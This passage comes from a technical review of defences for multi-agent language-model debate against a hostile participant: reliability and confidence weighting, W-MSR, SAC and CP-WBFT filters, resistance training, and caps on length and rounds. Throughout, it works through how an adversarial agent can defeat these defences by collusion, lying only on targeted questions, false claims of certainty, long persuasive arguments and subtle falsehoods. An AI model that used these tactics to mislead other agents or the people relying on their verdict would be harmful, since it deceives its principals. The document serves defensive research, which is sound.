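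Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that needs no answer key. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, adapt it to language models. It starts with a guess at each agent's reliability and repeats two calculations:

1. For each question, use the current reliabilities to estimate how likely each proposed answer is to be right.
2. Set each agent's new reliability to the average of these probabilities over the answers it gave.

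An agent that often agrees with reliable agents becomes more reliable itself, which in turn raises the agents that agree with it. The calculation stops when the reliabilities settle. With π for an agent's reliability and m for the number of proposed answers other than the right one, its weight on a question is

w = log(π × m / (1 − π))

With two proposed answers, m is 1 and this is the classical formula, which gives an agent a positive weight if it is right more than half the time. The threshold falls as the number of proposed answers grows, so with four, an agent only needs to be right more than 25% of the time.

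Rozza and colleagues tested the method on 1,560 questions, using nine models with up to 3 billion parameters. Letting each model split its vote across several answers, according to how strongly it favoured each one, raised accuracy by 8.4 points over a majority vote. Adding the estimated weights raised accuracy by another 5.5 points, to 76.9%. That was 2.0 points higher than the best single model and about the same as the accuracy with weights fitted to questions with known answers.

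Each agent's reliability is kept between 0.02 and 0.98, so the highest possible weight on a two-option question is 3.89. An agent at this limit has as much weight as 4.6 honest agents that are each right 70% of the time. But it can only gain that weight through its answers, not by claiming it.

Two colluding agents that keep giving the same wrong answer can earn a high weight, because the weighting method assumes that agents err independently and so treats their agreement as evidence that both are reliable. Rozza and colleagues describe an extension that allows for a lure, a wrong answer that attracts a group of agents together, but their default method doesn't include it.

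An adversary working alone can answer honestly most of the time and lie only on the questions it is targeting. With 90% accuracy on past questions, it gets a weight of 2.20, enough to outvote two honest agents with a combined weight of 1.69. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) has each agent look up how its peers performed in similar past debates and mark a response as high confidence only if that record is good enough. This may make the attack harder, because an adversary that had lied on similar questions would lose its good rating for them, but the record can't be used to identify the adversary before its first lie.

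### ReConcile

In *ReConcile*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) developed an early confidence-weighted vote for LLM debates. ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 each gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence score between 0 and 1. They then read one another's responses and scores and revised their own for up to three rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. Because the models nearly always gave high scores, the software spread the scores out before counting the votes.

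| Stated confidence | Vote weight |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 |
| 90% to just under 100% | 0.8 |
| 80% to just under 90% | 0.5 |
| Above 60% and below 80% | 0.3 |
| 60% or less | 0.1 |

On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the weighted vote scored 79.0%, a majority vote scored 77.1%, and taking the most confident agent's answer scored 74.7%. In a separate comparison, weighting by the original confidence scores reached 78% and by the rescaled scores 79%. The evidence for this particular scale is weak, because Chen and colleagues chose the weights after trying several alternatives, and the gains over a majority vote and over the original scores amount to only one or two questions. Using three different models mattered much more, since three copies of ChatGPT scored 72.2% with the same procedure.

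The highest weight is ten times the lowest, so one adversary that claims 100% confidence can carry as much weight as ten hesitant agents. If honest agents state 70% confidence and an adversary states 99%, their weights are 0.3 and 0.8. The adversary then wins every vote in a panel of three, and a panel of seven is right 42.0% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a majority vote. Chen and colleagues did not test an adversary, and honest agents in their system probably stated more than 70%. Two honest agents that each state at least 90% would outvote any single adversary.

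An exaggerated score can also change how the honest agents vote, because ReConcile shows it to them. In *CRAwDAD*, models were more likely to change their answer when their opponent was more confident. It is unclear whether they responded to the number itself or whether the more confident arguments were also better.

### How well confidence tracks correctness

Even when the adversary can't set the confidence scores, weighting helps only if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Confident Liar*, using token probabilities in debates about essay grades. A constructor agent argued for a range of grades, and an auditor agent looked for faults in its case. GPT-5-mini then flagged responses with serious failures, such as invented evidence or contradictions.

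Confidence predicted these failures better for the constructor than for the auditor, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.804 compared with 0.634. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed response has lower confidence than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence also correlated more strongly with the judge's quality ratings for the constructor (0.335) than for the auditor (0.177).

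An adversary has to attack the honest agents' answers as well as defend its own, so the auditor's lower score may better indicate how well token probabilities could be used to detect it. Both figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the strongest results. All the debating agents were copies of GPT-4o-mini, and none was trying to deceive.

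Training can make stated confidence more useful. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents to state a confidence score from 0 to 10 and to take the others' scores into account. If w is the score as a fraction, an agent earns a reward proportional to log(w) when it is right and log(1 − w) when it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time does best by stating 70%. Before scaling, its average reward is −0.61 if it states 70% and −1.39 if it states 99%.

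The paper also proves that, in the model by Choi and colleagues, debate increases the expected weight on the right answer instead of leaving it unchanged if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right.

In the experiments, five copies of one model debated for five rounds.

| Model and method | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Exams (MMLU) | Graduate science (GPQA) | School science (ARC-Challenge) |
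|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, majority vote | 90.8% | 76.4% | 33.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary debate | 84.7% | 72.7% | 33.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, debate with confidence | 91.0% | 76.9% | 35.0% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, majority vote | 87.0% | 71.1% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary debate | 85.0% | 68.0% | 31.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, debate with confidence | 88.2% | 72.0% | 35.2% | 88.2% |

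Confidence made debate better than a majority vote in every column, although only by about a point or less on arithmetic and exams. Some of the improvement may come from training in general rather than from confidence. When Zhu and colleagues also selected more varied first answers, Llama agents scored 89.0% on arithmetic with confidence training and 89.1% with training that rewarded only correct answers. Confidence training did help Qwen agents, which scored 93.2% with it and 89.3% with the correctness-only training.

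An adversary reverses the theorem's condition because it is always wrong and can always state a confidence of 10. In the earlier example of two honest agents and a participant that is always wrong, an honest agent's expected share of weight on the right answer fell from 60% to 50% after one exchange. If the honest agents state 60% confidence, the adversary states 100%, and each answer is weighted in proportion to its stated confidence, that share falls to 48.5% instead. Zhu and colleagues could train every agent in their panel to state its confidence candidly, but an operator can't do this with an adversary.

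### When agents repeat one another

Log-odds weights treat every agreeing agent as independent evidence. If two agents each state a calibrated confidence of c₁ and c₂ in the same answer, the combined confidence is

c = c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

If two agents are each 80% confident in the same answer, treating their votes as independent gives a combined confidence of 94%. But if the second agent copied the first, the answer is still right only 80% of the time.

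Elahi and colleagues measured this error in 30 pairings of open models, each with one exchange of arguments. They multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount. The discount that best matched the actual results was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. For the two agents at 80%, a discount of 0.65 lowers the combined confidence from 94% to 86%.

The discount made the reported confidence much more accurate. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. In one of the two methods Elahi and colleagues tested, this error fell from 0.100 to 0.055 for confidence based on token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence.

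Multiplying every weight by 0.65 does not help the right answer win, because the weights keep the same order and the adversary still wins the votes it won before. To reduce the adversary's influence, the protocol would have to discount agents that repeat the same claim more than agents that reached their answers separately. This is difficult after a debate, because an honest agent that has adopted the adversary's answer may give its own explanation for it.

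### Recording confidence before the debate

Debate can also raise confidence without improving the answer. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue assigned sides of policy questions and privately estimate their chances of winning. The models' average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, although it should have been 50% because the two sides' chances add up to 100%. When models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance was 50%, their average estimate still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. These scores measure confidence in winning, which may behave differently from confidence in a factual answer.

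*CRAwDAD* found a similar rise in confidence in debates with right and wrong answers. Models that defended their answer did not become less confident after criticism, and those that changed it often became more confident in their opponent's answer. Persuasion can therefore switch a vote to the wrong answer and increase its weight.

Suppose the operator gives all three agents the same starting weight of 0.85, and the two honest ones choose the right answer, which wins by 1.69 to 0.85. If the adversary then persuades one of them, and that agent states 90% confidence, the wrong answer wins by 3.04 to 0.85. A majority vote would also have chosen the wrong answer, but the weighted result looks much more certain.

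Elahi and colleagues use a rule that could make this worse. It keeps an agent's revised answer only if the debate raised the agent's confidence by more than a set amount, and otherwise returns to the first answer. The rule helps separate useful corrections from harmful ones in honest debates, but under attack it would let through the changes the adversary argued for most convincingly.

They also test a vote that counts each agent's answers from before and after the exchange, with a separate weight for each. On MMLU, it scored 3.6 to 3.8 points higher than the best single agent in F1, a measure that combines missed and false answers. Such a vote would preserve some of the honest agents' original support, but its weights come from honest debates and could give too much influence to answers changed under pressure.

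The operator should therefore record each agent's confidence with its first answer. This prevents persuasion from affecting the weights, but it doesn't correct an honest agent that is confidently wrong. *CRAwDAD* recorded 577 cases in which debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. If the operator weights first answers by stated confidence, such mistakes get some of the largest weights.

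## Filtering messages and training agents to resist persuasion

Filters and training protect the honest agents during the debate, so the group can count their later answers, including any corrections. A filter limits what an agent reads, and training changes how it responds. Both have to work before the votes are counted, because no voting rule can recover a right answer that every agent has abandoned. Bringing in a different model can also protect honest votes, but filters and training work with the agents already on the panel.

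### W-MSR: discarding extreme values

Engineers first developed such filters for sensors and robots that have to agree on a number, such as a temperature or a position. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a rule called Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, or W-MSR. The operator chooses F, the number of adversaries that the network should withstand. In each round, every honest agent then follows four steps:

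1. It sorts the numbers from its neighbours, the agents whose messages it reads.
2. It discards the F largest numbers above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It discards the F smallest numbers below its own in the same way.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own number and those that remain.

Suppose F is 1 and an agent with the value 10 receives 8, 11, 12 and 50. It discards 8 and 50, then averages 10, 11 and 12 with equal weights and moves to 11. A plain average of all five values would have moved it to 18.2.

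An adversary can still influence the average, but it cannot pull an honest agent outside the range of the honest agents' current numbers. If an adversary's high number survives the filter, the agent must have discarded F other numbers at least as high. There are at most F adversaries, and one of them sent the surviving number, so at least one of the discarded numbers came from an honest agent. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram et al., 2022) confirms with a computer-checked proof that this limit holds in any network.

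Getting the honest agents to agree is harder, because the filter also removes numbers from honest agents. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) describes a network of two groups, each starting with its own number. Every agent discards the number it receives from the other group, so neither group ever changes its number, even with no adversary present.

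W-MSR therefore needs a network in which groups of agents have enough neighbours outside the group. For any two groups with no members in common, either every member of one group must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least F + 1 agents across the two groups must have that many neighbours outside their own group. With at most F adversaries, each sending the same number to everyone, the honest agents are guaranteed to agree if and only if the network meets this condition. A panel of three agents who all read each other meets it for one adversary. If adversaries can send different numbers to different agents, the panel needs at least 3F + 1 members, or four for one adversary.

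Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a similar filter on language models. Fifteen honest copies of a small Llama model had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. With two adversaries present, the honest copies agreed in one of ten trials without the filter and in all ten with it. The filter also worked in every trial with F set to 6 and only two or four adversaries present, so an operator may not need to know the exact number of adversaries. But these adversaries pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter is bound to catch them. Anand and Pappas warn that a more sophisticated adversary could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range. The task also had no right answer, so any shared number counted as a success.

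Most debates have a right answer, and the options in a multiple-choice question have no largest or smallest. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts W-MSR to debate by treating a rare answer as an extreme one. Each honest agent drops the reply whose answer has the least support among those that disagree with its own.

The guarantee for numbers does not carry over to this rule. In a panel of three honest agents and one adversary, the rule is certain to remove the adversary's reply only if the reader's two honest peers agree on a different answer. It can also remove the right answer, which is the least-supported reply when one honest peer gives it, the other has already adopted the adversary's answer, and the reader holds a third.

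### CP-WBFT: following confident agents

A filter can also go by confidence. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed CP-WBFT, short for confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance:

1. Each agent answers, and the software measures its confidence.
2. An agent adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself.
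3. The software averages the confidence behind each answer and returns the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters matters only in a tie.

The software takes the measurement by either asking the agent for a number or running a classifier on the model's internal activations. The classifier averages the activations over the answer, condenses them to 256 numbers, and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. With the best settings, it classified 84% to 95% of test answers correctly, but it needs access to the activations of every model, including the adversary's.

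CP-WBFT has no proven limit on how many adversaries it can tolerate, and no proven network conditions under which it works. When every agent reads every other agent's messages, the most confident agent can decide the outcome alone. A panel of seven can therefore reach the right answer even when six agents are wrong, if the correct agent is the most confident, but a single adversary with the highest confidence score can also determine the panel's answer.

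Zheng and colleagues tested panels of seven agents, six of which were "Byzantine". The table shows the share of all seven agents that answered school arithmetic problems correctly before and after the protocol.

| Network | Stated confidence | Confidence from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 70.0% → 90.0% | 14.3% → 100% |
| Chain | 70.0% → 81.4% | 14.3% → 42.9% |
| Star with a Byzantine agent at the centre | 67.1% → 68.6% | 14.3% → 28.6% |

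The group's final answer was right on at least 90% of the problems in every row. On questions about the safe handling of requests, activations worked equally well, but stated confidence raised the agents' accuracy only from 25.7% to 30.0% in the fully connected panel and lowered it from 20.0% to 8.6% in a tree-shaped one.

The Byzantine agents here were weaker models giving their best answers, not deliberately misleading ones. In the tests of stated confidence, they were GPT-3.5-turbo, alongside an honest GPT-4o-mini. In the fully connected panel, 70% of the seven agents' initial answers were right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six Byzantine agents must have been right about 65% of the time.

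### SAC: scoring each neighbour's reply

To keep an adversary from simply claiming certainty, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, have the reader do the scoring. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), every agent first answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1. In each round, it then does the following:

1. It reads its neighbours' replies and rates each one for correctness, using its own model.
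2. It picks out the replies that score below its own and discards the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It writes a new answer after rereading the remaining replies with their scores, and may keep its old answer.

If an agent scores its own answer at 0.7 and its neighbours' replies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, with F equal to 1, it discards only the reply at 0.2. If the neighbours' replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, it discards nothing. DecentLLMs combines scores from several agents to choose the group's answer, whereas a SAC agent uses only its own scores to decide what to read.

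SAC assumes that each agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, including honest agents that are wrong. The network must also be (F + 1)-robust, which means that of any two separate groups, at least one must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. Every agent then still has messages to read after filtering, and discarding messages cannot split the network into isolated parts. The counting argument behind W-MSR also implies that no reply a reliable agent keeps scores lower than the worst-scoring reply from another reliable agent. This guarantee covers only scores, and a false answer with a convincing argument may score well.

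In the main tests, seven agents debated for six rounds with F set to 3. The adversaries replayed stored answers from a weak model and claimed full confidence. Lee and colleagues ran CP-WBFT under the same conditions. These results come from panels in which every agent read every other agent's messages.

| Competition or benchmark | Adversaries | Strong agents' accuracy with CP-WBFT | Strong agents' accuracy with SAC |
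|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

A single false claim of certainty made CP-WBFT fail on AIME, a mathematics competition. SAC was far more robust, and on MATH-500 it also raised the accuracy of the two weaker honest agents from 42% to 55%. But a scorer can easily reject a replayed answer from a weak model, because it wasn't written to persuade. SAC also depends on honest agents scoring replies accurately. An agent that is overconfident in a wrong answer can give its neighbours' correct replies low scores, discard them and keep its own.

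The scoring adds to the cost. Seven agents debating for six rounds need 49 model calls without SAC and 91 with it.

### The filters against a trained persuader

Ju and colleagues compared all three filters under the same attack. Three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B, one of them instructed to be suggestible, debated 400 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds with a fourth agent, a model trained to persuade them of a chosen wrong answer. The researchers used three random seeds and measured the share of honest agents that ended with the right answer. Recovery here compares each defended score with the undefended panel, which scored 68.9% without an attack and 25.4% with one.

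| Defence | No attack | Under attack | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | – |
| W-MSR | 68.4% | 46.1% | 48% |
| SAC | 68.3% | 36.8% | 26% |
| CP-WBFT | 67.9% | 32.3% | 16% |

The filters lowered accuracy by about a point or less when there was no attack, but even the best one restored less than half of the accuracy lost under attack. These figures exclude the adversary's vote, which an operator would have to count if they could not tell which agent was hostile.

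W-MSR probably did best because it ignores how convincing a reply is. When two honest peers agree, the adversary's answer usually has the least support, however well the adversary argues for it. If the adversary persuades one of those peers, its answer gains support and the filter becomes much less useful.

In SAC, the honest model scores the same arguments that mislead it. An argument persuasive enough to change an agent's answer will often get a good score from that agent. The judges that Cai and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

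In a separate game, Ju and colleagues had three honest agents try to meet at one position on a line. The agents succeeded in 45.8% of games without an adversary and in 30.4% when a fourth agent moved at random. The W-MSR filter raised the success rate against the random agent to 66.1%, higher than with no adversary, but raised it against the trained adversary only from 14.0% to 23.3%. A filter's success against a crude attack is therefore a poor predictor of its success against a skilled one.

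### Why CP-WBFT did so much worse

A recovery of 16% is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores that Zheng and colleagues report. The type of fault partly explains the difference. Low confidence can reveal a weaker model's mistake, but a persuader causes harm through its arguments. In Ju and colleagues' version, each agent reads only messages from neighbours at least as confident as itself. The least certain agents therefore read the most messages, and they are probably the easiest to persuade. A confident agent that is wrong does not see corrections from less confident peers.

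The original task was also easier because of its models and questions. Zheng and colleagues paired stronger and weaker models and picked ten questions per task on which they performed differently, so a score that was higher for the stronger model would also be higher for the right answer. In the later test, the honest agents were copies of one model, so confidence scores had to be higher for that model's right answers than for its wrong ones.

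The two papers also measured confidence and success differently. The perfect scores came from measuring confidence from activations, whereas Ju and colleagues used the probability that a model gave to its chosen option. They expected this to favour the filter, because the adversary has to give an assigned answer, which its model usually considers improbable. They only hid messages, and didn't make agents copy a more confident neighbour or choose the final answer by average confidence, so their result is for an adaptation of CP-WBFT, not the complete protocol.

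Zheng and colleagues included all seven agents in their score, whereas Ju and colleagues left the adversary out of theirs. Most of the rise from 14.3% to 100% in Zheng and colleagues' score came from the six Byzantine agents adopting the honest agent's answer, which a real adversary would not do.

### Fewer connections

An operator can also connect each agent to only some of the others, which limits whose messages it reads without having to judge any of them. Ju and colleagues tried this in the game on a line, with five honest agents and one adversary. When all the agents were connected to each other, the adversary cut the rate of agreement from 38.4% to 17.7%. On a ring, where the adversary was connected to only two agents, the rate fell from 10.9% to 1.7%. The drop on the ring was smaller in percentage points, but agents on a ring rarely agreed even without an adversary.

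A star network worked well when the agent at its centre was honest and had been told to be stubborn. The honest agents agreed in 80.4% of games without the adversary and in 88.1% when the adversary was at an outer point. When the adversary was at the centre, they agreed in only 1.8%. A star is therefore a good choice only if the operator can trust the agent at the centre. That agent would also need to be right, because this game, like the one Anand and Pappas used, rewarded agreement on any position.

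### Training on attacked debates

Filters leave the honest agents as easy to persuade as before. Ju and colleagues also trained the agents themselves, an approach known as adversarial training:

1. They ran debates with the adversary and saved what each honest agent had read before every reply.
2. For each saved case, they looked up the answer that the same agent had given in the same round of a debate without the adversary.
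3. They had the honest model write at least four new replies to the attacked debate.
4. They labelled a reply *consistent* if it gave the attack-free answer and *swayed* if it did not.
5. They trained the model to prefer a consistent reply over a swayed one.

The last step used direct preference optimization, which compares the model during training with its original version. For each pair of replies, the training reduces this loss:

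loss = −log σ(β × [log(c / c₀) − log(s / s₀)])

Here c and s are the probabilities that the model gives to the consistent and swayed replies, and c₀ and s₀ are those probabilities before training. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds. Before training, the ratios c/c₀ and s/s₀ are both 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the consistent reply becomes 1.5 times as likely and the swayed reply becomes half as likely, the loss falls to 0.640.

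The trained agents scored 68.8% under attack, nearly the same as the undefended panel's 68.9% without an attack. They also resisted a persuader from another research group that was not used in their training. It lowered ordinary agents to 42.8% but trained agents only to 68.1%, so training recovered 97% of the loss. Without an attack, the trained agents scored 71.3%, so the original adversary still lowered their score by 2.5 points.

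The method rewards an agent for giving the answer it would have given without the attack, whether or not that answer is right, so it needs no answer key. An agent that would have been wrong without the attack therefore learns to give the same wrong answer. But the attack-free answer comes from the same round of a real debate, so it includes any correction that the honest peers had made by then. The training rewards agents for accepting those corrections while the adversary argues against them, which may be why accuracy without an attack did not fall.

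Ju and colleagues did not retrain the persuader against the filters or the trained agents, so an attacker that adapted to these defenses might do more damage than the table shows. They tested one adversary at a time, with no colluders, no judge and no mix of honest models. The training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, so the agents might resist less well on other subjects. Training the agents also requires an operator to have training access to the honest models, which may be impossible when outside suppliers run them.

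### The cost of holding firm

A stubborn agent resists good arguments along with bad ones. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this trade-off with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to study how people's opinions change in a group. In a simplified form, an agent updates its belief in the right option as follows:

new belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ) × weighted average of its peers' beliefs

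The number γ is the agent's stubbornness. Suppose three honest agents each start with a belief of 70%, while an adversary always stays at zero. If each honest agent gives the adversary a share w of the weight in its average, their beliefs settle at

0.7γ / (γ + w − γw)

With no stubbornness, the honest agents end at zero, and the adversary wins completely. If they weight their three peers equally, a stubbornness of 0.2 leaves them at 30%, and 0.5 leaves them at 52.5%. But the higher stubbornness lowers the total weight they give their peers from 80% to 50%, so an honest agent that starts out wrong learns less from peers that are right.

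Lowering trust in only the adversary avoids much of this drawback. With stubbornness still at 0.2, cutting the adversary's weight from one third to one tenth raises the final belief from 30% to 50%. Abedini and colleagues propose a defence that adjusts trust between agents during the debate. They report that it limits the adversary's influence without preventing cooperation, but its success depends on lowering trust in the right agent.

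Training can have the same side effect as stubbornness. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained some models only to resist wrong arguments and others to accept right ones as well. They then tested each model on an equal mix of cases where it had given a right answer and the other agent argued for a wrong one, and cases where it was wrong and the other agent was right.

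| Model | Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resist-only training made the smaller model twice as likely to keep a right answer but cut its acceptance of corrections by two thirds. At these rates, the training helps overall only if more than 59% of the arguments the model receives try to talk it out of a right answer. The larger model became worse at both keeping right answers and accepting corrections. Some of its training runs produced models that refused to answer questions, which probably explains why it kept fewer right answers.

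A test of resistance alone would have missed this damage and made the resist-only model look best. On a separate set of persuasive falsehoods, that model adopted the false answer 15.1% of the time, compared with 22.7% for the balanced model and 60.8% for the untrained 70B model.

To create balanced training data, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had two small models discuss trivia questions and wrote out several possible replies at each turn. The replies formed a tree, in which each one received a score:

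score = 1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all the replies that directly follow it

A right reply followed by two right replies that end the discussion scores 3, while a wrong reply followed by one right reply scores 1. The training favoured the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, which sometimes meant standing firm and sometimes giving way. Examples of standing firm were more common, so the experimenters removed some to even out the numbers.

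Debates with the balanced model also produced more accurate answers. When the 8B and 70B models debated and neither had this training, each model's final accuracy was 68% to 75%, depending on which one spoke first. The range was 73% to 76% when the 70B model had balanced training, and 45% to 59% when it had resist-only training.

In an analysis of the balanced 8B model, the model changed its answer when it gave the alternative a high probability and its own answer a low one. How confident the other agent sounded made no clear difference. This behavior should help against an adversary that merely sounds certain, but less against a falsehood to which the model already gives a high probability. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not test their models against a trained persuader, and Ju and colleagues did not report how often their trained agents accepted a valid correction from a peer. An operator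 who trains agents to resist persuasion should measure both.

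## Capping tokens, rounds and compute

A cap limits how much every agent can write, argue or compute. Software can enforce it without knowing which agent is hostile or judging any arguments, whereas message filters and resistance training work only as well as a model can tell good arguments from bad ones. The adversary keeps its vote, so a cap helps only by reducing how many honest agents the adversary persuades.

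### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | How the operator enforces it | What the adversary loses |
|---|---|---|
| Visible length of each message | Stop the model, or cut its text, at a set number of tokens | The advantage of writing more than the others |
| Number of rounds | End the exchange after a set number | Repeated chances to persuade |
| Hidden reasoning | Limit how long the model reasons before it writes its message | Long planning of each argument |
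| Total compute | Count everything the agent generates, including drafts it never sends | The choice of its best argument out of many |

The operator's software can enforce limits on message length and rounds, whoever runs the agents. To limit length, it has to stop the model or cut its text, because an adversary can ignore a request for a short message. Either method can remove the end of an honest agent's message, where models often state their final answer.

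Limits on hidden reasoning and total compute are harder to enforce. If an outside supplier runs an agent, the operator sees only the messages the agent sends. An adversary could write fifty 100-token drafts and send one, and the operator would count 100 tokens instead of 5,000.

A protocol can also condense messages before passing them to other agents. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for answering questions about images, in which solver agents propose answers and reflector agents check them. An orchestrator merges the reflectors' comments on each answer into one summary, with questions for the solver to consider. This shortens a long hostile comment before it reaches the solver. However, the comment's false claim may survive in the summary, and an adversary can also mislead the orchestrator, which is also a model.

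### Longer hostile arguments

The main reason to cap message length is that longer falsehoods can be more persuasive. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested this on an agent that makes the final decision for a group. This agent read a question and five other agents' answers, in random order, before choosing an answer. Four of the five tried to answer correctly and gave one-sentence explanations. The fifth argued for a wrong answer in one sentence to three paragraphs. All six agents used the same model, Qwen2.5, with either 7 or 14 billion parameters.

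The effects were largest on BBQ, a test of social bias, for questions where a short passage states the answer. The table compares these questions with the exam questions in MMLU-Pro.

| Deciding agent and questions | No adversary | One-sentence argument | Three-paragraph argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, BBQ gender | 83.4% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| 14B, BBQ race | 94.2% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| 14B, MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
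| 7B, BBQ gender | 82.3% | 77.2% | 74.0% |
| 7B, BBQ race | 90.7% | 85.8% | 82.7% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 39.1% | 38.8% | 36.9% |

On these BBQ questions, the 14B agent lost about 10 points of accuracy when the adversary's argument grew from about 55 words to about 250. Limiting the adversary to one sentence would therefore recover about 80% of the accuracy lost to the long argument. For the 7B agent, it would recover only 39%, because even one adversarial sentence lowered its accuracy by about 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, there was little damage for a cap to prevent.

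Five-sentence and one-paragraph arguments had nearly the same word count, and the 14B agent scored nearly the same against both. This suggests that length matters more than layout.

One BBQ passage described a man who had just started counselling and a woman who was an experienced therapist at a crisis centre. The question was who counsels survivors of domestic violence. The adversary argued in five sentences that the passage gave too little information to tell. The deciding agent adopted this answer and some of the adversary's wording, although several honest agents had correctly named the woman.

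Ko and colleagues set argument lengths by instruction and kept the honest agents to one sentence throughout, so the longest hostile arguments were several times as long and had room for more claims. The results are a good reason to stop an adversary from writing more than everyone else, but they don't show how short a limit for all agents should be.

### Extra rounds

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, studied how the number of debate rounds affects a judge's resistance to misleading material. They used 600 questions with passages and altered half the passages to support a wrong answer. One debater defended the answer in the passage, and another defended the answer the model gave from memory. A judge using the same model read the passage and the debate and chose an answer after one, three or five rounds.

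| Judge | Sound passage, 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Misleading passage, 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 57.3% | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 56.7% | 92.3% | 93.3% | 35.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 55.7% | 94.7% | 97.0% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
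| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 83.3% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 14.0% | 17.0% |

Going from one round to three made every judge more likely to accept the passage, whether or not the passage was correct. After five rounds, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly answered 24.7% of the questions with misleading passages. It would have scored 47.7% by answering from memory alone.

Extra rounds reduced accuracy most when the errors were small. When a passage changed a number by 20 (for a date, 20 years), Sonnet's accuracy fell from 46.7% after one round to 3.3% after five. When the change was 200, it fell only from 56.7% to 46.7%. An adversary may therefore gain more from a long debate if its falsehood is subtle than if it is obvious.

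A single round gives better protection, but it also makes judges reject many sound passages. Let G be the accuracy that extra rounds add on sound passages and L the accuracy that they cost on misleading ones. Stopping early is better on average only if the share of misleading passages is greater than

G / (G + L)

Going from one round to three raises Sonnet's score by 37.0 points on sound passages and lowers it by 20.3 on misleading ones, so stopping after one round is better only if more than 65% of passages are misleading. For the other four judges, the threshold is between 69% and 89%. Stopping Sonnet after three rounds instead of five is much easier to justify, because its score is only 0.7 points lower on sound passages and is 5.3 points higher on misleading ones, which gives a threshold of 11%.

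Stopping early reduces accuracy less when a debate ends in a vote. Ferreira and colleagues ran ten honest teams of mixed models for different numbers of rounds. Average accuracy was 84.6% with a vote over the first answers, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after two to four exchanges. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell after the first exchange.

The Llama-70B agents that Nilayam and colleagues tested also got nearly all of the benefit of an honest newcomer in one exchange, while a hostile newcomer did only about half of its damage in that time. Stopping there would have kept the benefit and avoided the rest of the damage.

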